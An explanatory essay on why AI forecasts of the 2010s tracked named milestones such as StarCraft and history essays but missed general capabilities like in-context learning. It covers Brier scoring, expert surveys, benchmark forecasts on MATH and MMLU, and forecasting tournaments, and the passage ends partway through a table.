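# Why AI forecasts track named milestones and miss general capabilities

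## What a forecasting question needs, and what in-context learning is

AI forecasting means putting dates or probabilities on future advances in artificial intelligence. Governments want such forecasts so that they can adapt policy in time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers on when AI would manage a list of particular feats. The median answer was six years for beating the best human players of the computer game StarCraft 2, and a little under ten for writing a high-school history essay that would earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors. Four years later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model that could take up a new task after a few examples of it in the text a user typed.

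Many people have concluded from this contrast that AI forecasters track named feats and miss general abilities. The online essay *Scaling hypothesis*, an early and blunt statement of this view, counted GPT-3's "unpredicted meta-learning" (roughly, having learned how to learn) as evidence that AI researchers "have no coherent model of how AI progress happens". Whether the record supports this view depends on what counts as a forecast, a general ability and a miss.

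### The parts of a forecasting question

A forecasting question consists of an event, a date, and resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance for settling it. For example, "An AI system writes a good history essay by 2026" has an event and a date, but people could still argue about it for years afterwards. It has no rules for who grades the essay, whether someone may pick the best of twenty attempts, or whether a private test by the software's maker counts.

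Metaculus, an online platform where people post probabilities for future events, treats these rules as the "backbone" of a question. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* advise question writers to define every term, name a public source for the answer, and plan for that source disappearing. They also recommend the psychologist Philip Tetlock's clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively whether the event happened. One of the examples that have difficulty passing is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", because nobody has settled how to tell one kind of AI goal from another. For vague but important topics, the platform suggests asking several narrow, related questions. On whether the United States will decline as a world power, these could cover the country's rank by GDP, the dollar's place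 among reserve currencies and the size of the public debt.

Vague criteria make a question hard to resolve even when everyone thinks the event is clear. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, by the research group Rethink Priorities, describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would be selling meat grown from cell cultures. Near the end of 2021 it was still unclear who had won, because the parties had not defined "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant". An arbiter had to define the terms more precisely afterward.

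Someone writing a question about timing can fix the year and ask for a probability ("how likely is this by 2026?"), or fix the probability and ask for a year ("by when is this 50% likely?"). Both forms have a lead time, the gap between making the forecast and the date it is about. Long lead times make AI forecasts useful for planning, but a forecaster may wait a decade to find out how good the forecast was.

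### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. The score for one question is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster stated and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

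Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His version adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the modern figure. In his worked example, it rained on three of ten days, and the forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another and forecast a 30% chance of rain every day would have scored 0.42.

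Brier wanted a scoring rule that forecasters could not game. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely. Stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Stating 1.0, to look bold, gives 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse. Whatever probability forecasters believe, they get the lowest expected score by stating it.

A forecaster has to answer many questions to show skill. Stating 0.6 where 0.7 is right worsens the score by only 0.01 per question on average, and a single outcome is almost no evidence of which number was better. This is why researchers reserve "superforecaster" for people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts over many questions, mostly political and economic ones.

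### Milestones, benchmarks and language models

A milestone is a named task, such as beating the best StarCraft players, that people treat as a dated event when an AI system first achieves it. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that the tasks should represent real-world usage, though benchmarks vary widely in how well they do. A benchmark becomes a milestone once somebody picks a threshold, such as the first score above 90%. Both work well for forecasting questions because people can look up the answers.

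A general capability is an ability that raises performance on many tasks, including tasks nobody trained or tested for, which makes it harder to specify. An unnamed capability is one that no forecasting question covered at the time, even if researchers had a word for it.

The general capability discussed here arose in language models. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word (or piece of a word) that might come next. To produce text, it picks a likely word, adds it to the end and repeats. The program contains a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. In pre-training, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes, developers feed the model an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts badly. Developers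 then usually refine the model by training it further on narrower material, a step called fine-tuning.

Loss is the measure of how badly the model predicts. For each word of a test text, take the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, and take the negative logarithm of it. Loss is the average:

loss = −(1/*N*) × [ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ], where *N* is the number of words.

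A word the model assigned a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum before averaging, and one it assigned 1% adds 4.6. Some researchers prefer to quote perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) treats loss and perplexity as equivalent and argues that developers should use them to compare their models.

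Developers still follow this number closely. Analysts at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the same unseen code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

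Scale means how many weights a model has, how much text it trains on, and how much computation the training uses. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss from these three quantities. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare the quantities to ingredients in a chemical reaction. In their account, increasing all three together lowers loss predictably, but too little of one limits the effect of the others. They also found that, on average, lower loss tends to go with better performance on many tasks, though the link is loose. Loss doesn't measure performance on any particular task, so a forecaster can predict next year's loss accurately and still not know whether the model will be able to add three-digit numbers.

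### A task inside a prompt

The text that a user gives a language model to continue is called a prompt. Here is a short one, made of invented words:

> plim → plimora
> dosk → doskora
> fent → fentora
> brask →

A capable model continues with "braskora". If the prompt had held only the last line, nothing in it would have favoured that ending over thousands of others. The three pairs above it make the continuation that repeats their pattern by far the most probable, and the model produces a probable continuation, as it always does. Its weights don't change, so without the pairs in the prompt it is no better at predicting what follows "brask" than it was before. If the pairs are instead English words and their French translations, the same model translates, and if they are film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", it sorts reviews.

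In-context learning is a model's ability to do a new task from instructions or examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Brown and colleagues distinguish three cases by the number of examples. A few-shot prompt typically has 10 to 100 examples, a one-shot prompt has one, and a zero-shot prompt has only an instruction in ordinary language.

Because the words were invented, the model can't have memorised the answer, but it may have seen the general pattern, a word followed by the same word with an ending, in many grammar tables. It may therefore have recognised the task rather than learned it afresh. Brown and colleagues chose terms that cover both possibilities. They also tried invented words themselves. Given the definition "To 'screeg' something is to swing a sword at it", GPT-3 wrote a sentence in which people "screeghed at each other", which is awkward but shows some grasp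 of how English verbs work. This demonstration covered only a handful of words and wasn't scored.

In-context learning is easy to confuse with emergent abilities, which are skills that researchers measure as absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the two. In-context learning can improve gradually as models grow. So an ability may surprise people because it appeared abruptly or because nobody was tracking its slow improvement.

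The older way to build a system for the "-ora" words was to gather a large set of pairs with the right answers filled in and train a network on them. The resulting network would add "-ora" and do nothing else. Fine-tuning a pre-trained language model saves some of the work, but according to Brown and colleagues it still typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. It also changes the weights, so each task gets its own version of the model. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term "foundation model" for a single model that serves as the common basis for many tasks.

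When every task needs its own data and its own team, it makes sense to forecast each task separately. For translation, a forecaster can ask who is working on it, how good their system is and how fast it has been improving. But a model that takes its task from the prompt can make many tasks possible at about the same time, including some that no team had set out to solve. A forecaster who treats the dates when these tasks become possible as independent will then be wrong about many of them together.

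### A concept, a question and a date

Bommasani and colleagues write that in-context learning was "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". Saying it was not anticipated could mean several things, each of which needs different evidence.

Forecasters may have been asked about an ability and predicted the wrong date for it. The history essay forecast could only go wrong in this way, because people in 2016 knew what such an essay was and were asked about it. Such errors show up in the scores once enough questions have resolved.

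People may also have been able to describe the ability without anyone asking when it would arrive. The idea might appear in technical papers or conversation without anyone writing resolution criteria for it. A Brier score doesn't reflect this gap, because it averages only over the questions that somebody asked. A forecaster could have an excellent record on a hundred named tasks and never have been asked about the development that mattered most.

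Or people may have lacked the concept and so been unable to write the question. This is the hardest of these failures to establish, because people can have an idea without having a word for it, so one has to read what researchers wrote at the time. People can also have only part of a concept. Someone might have thought of a machine that learns new tasks from a few examples without realizing that training a program to predict text would produce one.

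Better forecasters can predict dates more accurately, and more question writers can add missing questions, but neither helps much with an ability that nobody can yet describe.

The claim about AI forecasting therefore has two parts, which need separate tests. The first is that forecasters in the 2010s tracked named milestones. This requires that they had questions about those milestones, which is easy to check, and that the dates they gave were reasonably close. If the dates were badly off, naming a task made the forecasts checkable but gave forecasters little foresight. The second is that forecasters missed general capabilities. This can be tested against the list of questions from the period and anything people wrote before 2020 about what larger models would be able to do. If some people did expect broad abilities to come from scale, a lack of imagination can't be the whole explanation,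 and we also need to ask why their expectation never became a question with a date.

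## What forecasters were asked in the 2010s

The 2016 survey that produced the StarCraft and essay forecasts included a long list of tasks, and later researchers reused much of that list. Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. The team developed its questions by interviewing machine-learning researchers. In 32 of the questions, it asked respondents for the dates of what it called narrow "milestones".

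AI Impacts, the research project that ran the survey, published the full wording in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Each respondent received a random four of the 32 tasks and estimated when each would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in under a year if it chose to. Some forecasts therefore rest on few answers. For example, only 24 people gave a date for StarCraft.

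Eight of the tasks involve games, among them poker, Go and Angry Birds. Seven involve written language and four involve speech. Three involve vision, three involve robotics, such as folding laundry, and mathematics, music and programming have two each. The remaining task is to experiment inside a virtual world and write down the equations that govern it. Some tasks fit more than one category. Telephone banking, for example, counts as speech here but also requires knowing what the customer wants.

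Several of the language tasks are broad, such as answering any "easily Googleable" factual question better than an expert with internet access, or giving good answers to questions with no definite answer, like "How safe is seeing a chiropractor?" Together with translation, the history essay and simple Python programs, they cover much of what people now use language models for. But respondents dated each task separately and had no place to record a belief that several would arrive together because one system would do them all.

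### The tasks closest to general learning

Four of the 32 tasks come close to asking about the ability to learn something new from very little:

- Recognise an object in real-world scenes after seeing one labelled image of it. The example is spotting platypuses in nature photos after seeing a single platypus.
- Sort images of unfamiliar objects into classes, after training on labelled images from completely different classes.
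- Play a randomly selected computer game about as well as a human novice, after less than ten minutes of play.
- Translate a newly discovered language as well as a team of experts, using a single document that exists in both languages, like the Rosetta Stone.

Other tasks limited how much a system could practise. One was to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they had played. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. Another was to beat novices at half of all Atari video games after twenty minutes of training play. For both of these, as well as the single-image task and a second Atari task, the survey team cited *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, in which Lake and colleagues compare human and machine learning. So the team knew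 the research on learning from few examples and tried to turn it into forecasting questions.

But each of these questions ties the ability to one kind of material. A program that recognises a platypus from one photo may be unable to do anything with a sentence. GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a prompt, but it worked only with text, so it couldn't attempt the image and game tasks. A forecaster could have dated all four tasks perfectly without predicting when a single model would translate, sort film reviews and inflect invented words from examples in its prompt.

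The Rosetta Stone task is the nearest match, since the system has to do a new text task from material supplied on the spot. But its threshold is very high. A system would first show the ability long before it could match a team of experts on a difficult language, so GPT-3's awkward use of "screeghed" would not have met it.

Respondents mostly expected quick learning to come later than expert performance. They expected AI to play a randomly chosen game at novice level in 12.4 years, but to beat the best StarCraft players in six. They gave 16.6 years for the Rosetta Stone task and eight for ordinary translation at the level of a bilingual amateur. The twenty-minute Atari task was an exception at only 6.6 years, perhaps because beating novices at half the games is a fairly low standard.

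Readers of the paper were also less likely to notice these tasks, because Grace and colleagues included a milestone in their main timeline only if they could describe it accurately with a short label. That rule excluded the random game, the Rosetta Stone task and the twenty-minute Atari task. It also excluded some ordinary feats, such as imitating a new Taylor Swift song, and the timeline did include the Go task. Still, a question about learning usually has to specify what the system may have seen beforehand, which is hard to fit on a label.

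### The list three years later

The next big survey had fewer questions of this kind. In late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, approached authors from the 2018 editions of the same two conferences and analysed forecasts from 296 of them. They kept 18 of the 32 milestones. Both image-learning tasks survived, but the random game, the Rosetta Stone task, the twenty-minute Atari task and the limited-practice Go task all went. (A small group of people from the 2016 survey got their old questions again.)

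The new milestones were winning a hacking competition, finding a serious flaw in widely used software, driving better than the median human, assembling an IKEA chair and finishing open-world video games faster than people can. Zhang and colleagues report four additions in the main text of their paper but describe these five in the appendix. They looked for milestones that were important and easy to understand, that AI researchers would know something about, and that had clear resolution criteria.

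They also asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public" rather than when it would be "feasible", which makes it easier to tell whether it has happened. Some descriptions became more concrete. For example, the 2016 milestone for an AI-written novel required it to be good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list, while the 2019 version required it to reach the list.

These changes make sense for anyone who wants to score forecasts later, and they follow the same principles as Metaculus' advice to question writers. But they also favour public feats over abilities, because people can see whether a robot has assembled a chair without agreeing on a definition of generality. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they wanted milestones to be high-impact, easy to understand and possible to resolve in the real world, but could not always achieve all three.

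### Games as a measure of generality

Games took up even more of the attention outside the surveys. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, a 2017 notebook by Eckersley and Nasser at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, collected results from across the field. It contains no forecasts, but it shows what someone looking for measurable AI progress would have found. It lists 58 problems and 134 metrics, most of them benchmarks. Games account for 64 of the metrics, but 58 of those are individual Atari titles (with *Pitfall!* listed twice under different spellings), which somewhat exaggerates the interest in games. If all the Atari titles counted as one metric, games would have seven out of 77 and vision would lead with 27.

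The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage also focused on games in his personal forecasts. He published 13 predictions with confidence levels for 2017, and nine concerned games, including typical scores across the Atari games, progress on StarCraft and whether any human would defeat AlphaGo. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) revisits these predictions alongside his earlier posts. He thought general game playing was "one of the better (though still partial) measures of cross-domain learning" available, so his interest in games went beyond narrow feats.

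As Brundage explains, researchers usually produce an Atari score by copying one untrained system and training each copy separately on one of dozens of games. A high score shows that the learning method works on many games, but each trained copy specializes in one. Progress on Atari could therefore have continued for years without showing whether a single trained model would be able to take on a new task from its prompt.

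Eckersley and Nasser's notebook and Brundage's list also contain attempts to ask about general learning directly. The notebook has a section called "Learning to Learn", with entries for learning from a single example and for transfer learning (applying what a system learned in one setting to a different one). Neither entry has a metric. Some draft metrics for transfer between arcade games remain in the code as inactive comments, with a note that they need to be more specific, for example "play galaga well having trained on Xenon 2". The section's only active metric is to solve every other solved problem in the notebook with a single system. That would have tested breadth, but it was very demanding, since the system would have had to play chess, transcribe speech and label photographs.

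Brundage gave a 70% chance that "something really impressive in transfer learning" would happen in 2017. Any of four things would have been enough: a paper in *Science* or *Nature*, a keynote talk at a major conference, widespread coverage in the technology press, or agreement among seven out of ten experts. These criteria all concern how people would react, not what a system would have to do. At the end of the year Brundage consulted Sebastian Ruder, a transfer-learning researcher, who thought most experts would see significant progress but would struggle to agree on a particular achievement. Brundage marked the forecast false and called it under-specified.

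This is one of the clearest cases in the decade of a forecaster trying to predict when general learning would arrive. He had a concept and a probability, but he did not describe the ability in a way that two people could check and agree on.

The EFF notebook also lists three metrics for predicting text, under the heading "Accurate modelling of human language". One is perplexity on a standard collection of English sentences. Scores of this kind improved as developers built the larger models in which in-context learning appeared. The notebook lists text prediction and learning to learn as separate problems, and doesn't connect them.

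### What was on the lists, and in what proportion

Forecasters in the 2010s were often asked about games, less often about speech, and rarely about image synthesis.

| Subject | Grace and colleagues, 2016 survey | Eckersley and Nasser, 2017 metrics | Brundage, forecasts for 2017 | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 8 | 64 | 9 | 4 |
| Written language | 7 | 17 | 0 | 3 |
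| Speech | 4 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Recognising images and video | 2 | 27 | 0 | 2 |
| Making images and video | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Robots and vehicles | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mathematics, science and programming | 5 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Music | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Learning across tasks | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 134 | 13 | 23 |

Games make up a quarter of the 2016 milestones, almost half of the EFF metrics and more than two-thirds of Brundage's forecasts, but only about a sixth of the 2019 list. Speech appears on all four lists but makes up at most about an eighth of any of them.

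The 2016 survey's only item on making pictures was producing a realistic video of a filmed scene from a different angle. No item involved making a picture from a description. Eckersley and Nasser did list the problem of generating a complex scene, "e.g. a baboon receiving their degree", but their only metric for it concerns generating images like those in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. Researchers were building image synthesis systems in the 2010s, and anyone who remembers the subject as a common forecasting topic is probably thinking of that work.

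Seven of the 32 milestones in 2016 involved written language, only one fewer than involved games. Forecasters were asked about essays, novels, translation and general knowledge, but not about any ability that would help with all of them.

### Questions about human-level machines

Broad questions were common too, but nearly all were about machines that match or surpass people. Zhang and colleagues counted 19 surveys on the timing of human-level AI, the first from 1972. They also cite an AI Impacts estimate of around 1,300 public predictions on the subject as of 2018.

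One of the more detailed surveys took place in 2009, at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human intelligence. For *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) asked 21 participants when AI would pass the Turing test by conversing well enough to seem human, solve problems as well as a third-grade pupil, do Nobel-quality science, and go beyond human level. The journal version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), reports that participants disagreed strongly about the order of these milestones as well as their timing.

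The third-grade milestone is unusual because it requires a wide range of ability at a modest level. One participant thought it might be reached first, since "advances in natural language processing" could get a machine through a third-grade exam without making it as intelligent as a child. This participant saw that a language-processing system might do well on school tests in general, but raised the point as an objection to the milestone, and nobody seems to have asked when such a system would arrive.

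Later polls were simpler. At the same conference series in 2011, 60 participants answered two questions, on when AGI would appear and whether it would benefit humanity, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, this version posted in 2025) reports a better-known survey from 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts about a machine able to do most jobs no worse than an ordinary person, a definition that also appears in AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*.

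Grace and colleagues made that definition stricter, saying that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also asked about automating four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then all occupations, and the answers changed greatly with the wording. For the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues loosened the definition to machines that are "collectively able" to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

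The 2016 and 2019 definitions refer to "machines" in the plural, so many specialised programs, each built for one job, would satisfy both if together they covered enough of the work. Even the broadest questions in these surveys therefore did not require any one system to be general. They were about how much human work AI could do, and a respondent could expect AI to take over that work one task at a time.

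A Metaculus question of January 2020 did require a single system. It asked when the first "weakly general" AI would be publicly announced, a few months before OpenAI described GPT-3. The system had to pass four tests:

- hold a conversation well enough to pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences where it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
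- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admissions exam, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten such exams;
- learn to play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The system also had to be "unified" enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem, so that a combination of four specialised programs wouldn't qualify. This is much closer to testing general capability than any of the 2016 milestones. But the four tests were still named tasks, and a system that could learn hundreds of new text tasks from a prompt would fail if it couldn't play one Atari game.

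### The missing middle

Grace and colleagues write that they meant HLMI to capture "general AI", in contrast with "narrow AI". A system like GPT-3 fits neither category easily, because it could attempt a very wide range of text tasks but fell far short of human workers in most jobs. The census has dozens of questions about single tasks and a smaller group about machines that rival people at tasks of every kind. Between these groups are the 2009 question about a third-grade pupil, Brundage's transfer-learning forecast and, at the very end of the period, the Metaculus question.

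Metaculus also had a growing number of questions on AI, as Brundage noted at the start of 2018. Forecasts made in conversation or on social media are easily lost, and Brundage found his own earlier ones by searching his tweets for words like "predict" and "expect". One from March 2016 said that within a few years Google, IBM, Facebook and others would have impressive but limited dialogue systems. He later judged it probably too vague. The census can show what the main lists left out, but it can't rule out that someone asked about it elsewhere, because a fuller search might find more forecasts like this one.

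Researchers were also interested in generality. In the 2016 survey, 74 of them described what people who worry about AI misunderstand, and nine of the 74 (12%) said that people underestimate how far AI is from generality or open-ended tasks. According to AI Impacts, the survey also asked respondents how much less AI as a whole would have advanced over the previous ten years if the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of five instead of twenty. The median answer was 50% less. Many of these researchers therefore believed that cheaper computing had contributed a great deal to AI's progress, but the survey did not ask what a system might be able to do if its developers trained it with far more computing power.

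## How forecasts of named tasks turned out

Many of the dates researchers gave in the 2016 survey have now passed. About six and a half years after the survey, Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, judged which of its 32 milestones AI systems had publicly met. The survey counted a milestone as "feasible" if labs could meet it with a year's work, so Levermore compared the results with the probabilities researchers had given for five and a half years ahead.

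Levermore judged that AI had met ten of the milestones, while the forecasts implied about nine. The researchers' Brier score was 0.21, somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Their score would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to come sooner by the same factor (0.29). So they were about right on the overall pace of progress up to early 2023.

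It is less clear that the researchers knew which tasks would come first. Levermore randomly shuffled the dates among the tasks once and got a worse score of 0.31, which suggests that the researchers had some idea of the order. But this is an easy test to beat, because shuffling puts confident forecasts on the wrong tasks. Someone who expected nine of the 32 milestones, without knowing which, would have given each a 28% chance and scored 0.22.

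Levermore's arithmetic shows where the errors were. It rounds each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, usually downward. Eight tasks come out at 50% or more, and four of them happened: winning at poker, sorting long lists, answering factual questions, and grouping images of unfamiliar objects. StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in twenty minutes and folding laundry did not. The other 24 tasks come out at 10%, and six of those happened:

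- writing simple Python programs
- transcribing speech
- answering open-ended factual questions
- answering questions that have no settled answer
- explaining its own moves in a game
- making a video of a scene from a new angle

Each of these six adds (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 to the total before averaging, and together they make up about 70% of that total. The rounding exaggerates the misses somewhat, since researchers had given all six even odds by the tenth year. Still, AI progressed faster than researchers expected in text and code and more slowly in games and robotics, a pattern Levermore also notes.

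Levermore's scoring uses only the respondents who gave a year for each probability, which was 13 people for assembling LEGO and 26 for translation, according to tables in Zhang and colleagues. Answers also depended on how the question was worded. When asked when AI would have a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song, the median respondent said in ten years. Other respondents, asked how likely this was within ten years, gave a median of 27.5%.

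### Disputes over what counts

Levermore's 90% interval for the number of milestones met was seven to 15. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum version of Levermore's post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, disagreed with several of the verdicts.

DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of human players but not the best. Levermore at first counted the milestone as met, then changed the verdict after a reader objected. Another reader thought either answer was reasonable. DeepMind had limited how fast AlphaStar could act, and without that limit it might well have beaten the champions.

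Under the Python milestone, the system could be given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted by quicksort, a standard sorting method. OpenAI's programming model Codex could write quicksort, but its training data included plenty of existing code. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts thought this disqualified Codex. Levermore argued that the restriction applied only to what the system receives when it does the task, and counted the milestone as met.

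Levermore marked the history essay task as not met, partly because a teacher had given two ChatGPT essays 9 out of 20 or lower. Soon afterwards, he accepted that Microsoft's new Bing chatbot could write a good enough essay. Counting the task as met would have worsened the researchers' score from 0.21 to 0.24. That change is larger than the gap between the researchers' score and the score of someone with no idea which tasks would come first.

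Researchers thought Angry Birds was 90% likely to be feasible for AI within six years, and a program that learns by trial and error seems well suited to it. Levermore thought it hadn't been achieved mostly because labs hadn't seriously tried. Levermore also guessed, without much confidence, that labs would have had a 40–50% chance of managing two of four such tasks if they had started a year earlier. Because the survey asked whether tasks would be feasible, which nobody can observe for an untried task, some of its forecasts are almost impossible to settle.

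### Ten years on

Grace and colleagues closed their survey on 28 June 2016, so its ten-year forecasts came due in mid-2026. They report that respondents expected 20 of the 32 tasks to be achieved within ten years. That count combines two question formats; among respondents asked to name years, the median forecast was ten years or less for 28 tasks. The four exceptions were translating a newly discovered language (20 years), writing a *New York Times* bestseller (30), winning the Putnam undergraduate mathematics competition (35), and producing theorems fit for top journals (50).

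AI has since reached the level of both mathematical tasks. The blog post *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. The Olympiad is for school pupils, but AI has also helped with research far beyond the level of undergraduate contests. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) says mathematicians have resolved long-standing problems with substantial help from AI, including the Erdős unit distance conjecture, two Navier–Stokes problems and the Riemann hypothesis. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, came in November 2026 and has been checked by computer.

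A strict judge might still doubt that the theorem milestone has been met, because it requires the system to come up with the theorems as well as prove them. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. But researchers in 2016 gave the whole task only a 10% chance within ten years, and AI has done the proving, which looked like the harder half.

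AI has fairly clearly achieved 13 of the tasks, counting Levermore's ten milestones, the essay and the two mathematical tasks. Translation at the level of a bilingual amateur is probably another, since some readers already counted it in 2023. Whether the remaining tasks count depends on their conditions. For example, *Planned Obsolescence* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished the game *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after playing for months, but the survey's random-game task allows less than ten minutes of practice. The total may well be close to 20, but researchers expected a different set of tasks, since AI has achieved two of the four they put furthest away.

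Later surveys make the 2016 result look partly lucky. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked about all the original tasks again in 2022 and 2023, whether or not AI had already done them. For 15 of the 18 tasks they compared across surveys, the forecasts were later than in 2016. Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* notes that ChatGPT and GPT-4 met several milestones, including the history essay, within months of the 2022 survey, though researchers had expected them to take years. The 2022 respondents did worse than those in 2016 despite having six more years of evidence and a much shorter period to forecast.

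### Two mathematics and exam benchmarks

Forecasts about benchmarks avoid most arguments over whether they came true, because they predict a score. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The best known are MATH, which contains problems from school mathematics contests and was published by Steinhardt's group, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice questions from high-school to postgraduate level.

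*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares forecasts for June 2022 with the results. Forecasters expected the best score on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, but it reached 50.3%. They expected the best score on MMLU to rise from 44% to 57.1%, and it reached 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. AI did somewhat better than they expected at recognising actions in video, and somewhat worse on images altered to fool it.

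The MATH result came from Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text. Its developers published the result a day before the deadline. Until then the best published score was about 7%, so the same forecast would have been too high if the contest had closed two days earlier. The timing doesn't fully explain the miss, though, because forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025.

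Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had been careless. Hypermind's interface limited how much uncertainty people could express, which made some forecasts too narrow. So he looked at a forecast without those limits, which he had bought for about $2,500 from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety had put only about a 25% chance on a score above 50.3% by 2026, but a model reached that level in 2022. MATH's creators had also been pessimistic, writing that accuracy was "increasing very slowly with model size" and that substantial progress would need better algorithms.

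Forecasts for the following year were better. In July 2022, after Minerva's result was known, Steinhardt published his own predictions. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the best MATH score a year later was 69.6%, close to the middle of his distribution, and that the MMLU result also fell well within his range. Forecasters on Metaculus did about as well or slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters again put MMLU far too low, even though Steinhardt had warned publicly that combining two existing models would probably beat their median.

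Readers also disagreed about whether the MATH forecast allowed tools. Shortly after the 2023 deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH with a tool that let it write and run programs. One reader saw nothing in the Metaculus question that excluded this. Another replied that the creators had always meant the test to be taken without a calculator, because a solver with one can try a thousand possibilities on some problems.

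### Beyond benchmarks

Metaculus forecasters also took part in a larger tournament that covered more than test scores. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023. The forecasts had no overall bias because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' share prices, though this could be chance.

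Some of the overestimates are weak evidence about AI. Several misses on computing power came from a temporary jump in graphics chip prices, which Prieto attributes to supply shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend mostly on conference deadlines.

Prieto scored the forecasts by comparing the probability they gave the true value with what it would get if probability were spread evenly over the allowed range. On average, the forecasts gave it about 1.6 times as much, compared with about 4.5 times for all numerical questions on Metaculus. Peter Mühlbacher, who works for Metaculus, thought this comparison somewhat unfair because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on the site.

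### Experts against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts, brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants answered 172 questions on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that have resolved so far. Four concern AI ability, and both groups had thought the actual outcomes unlikely:

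| Outcome | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
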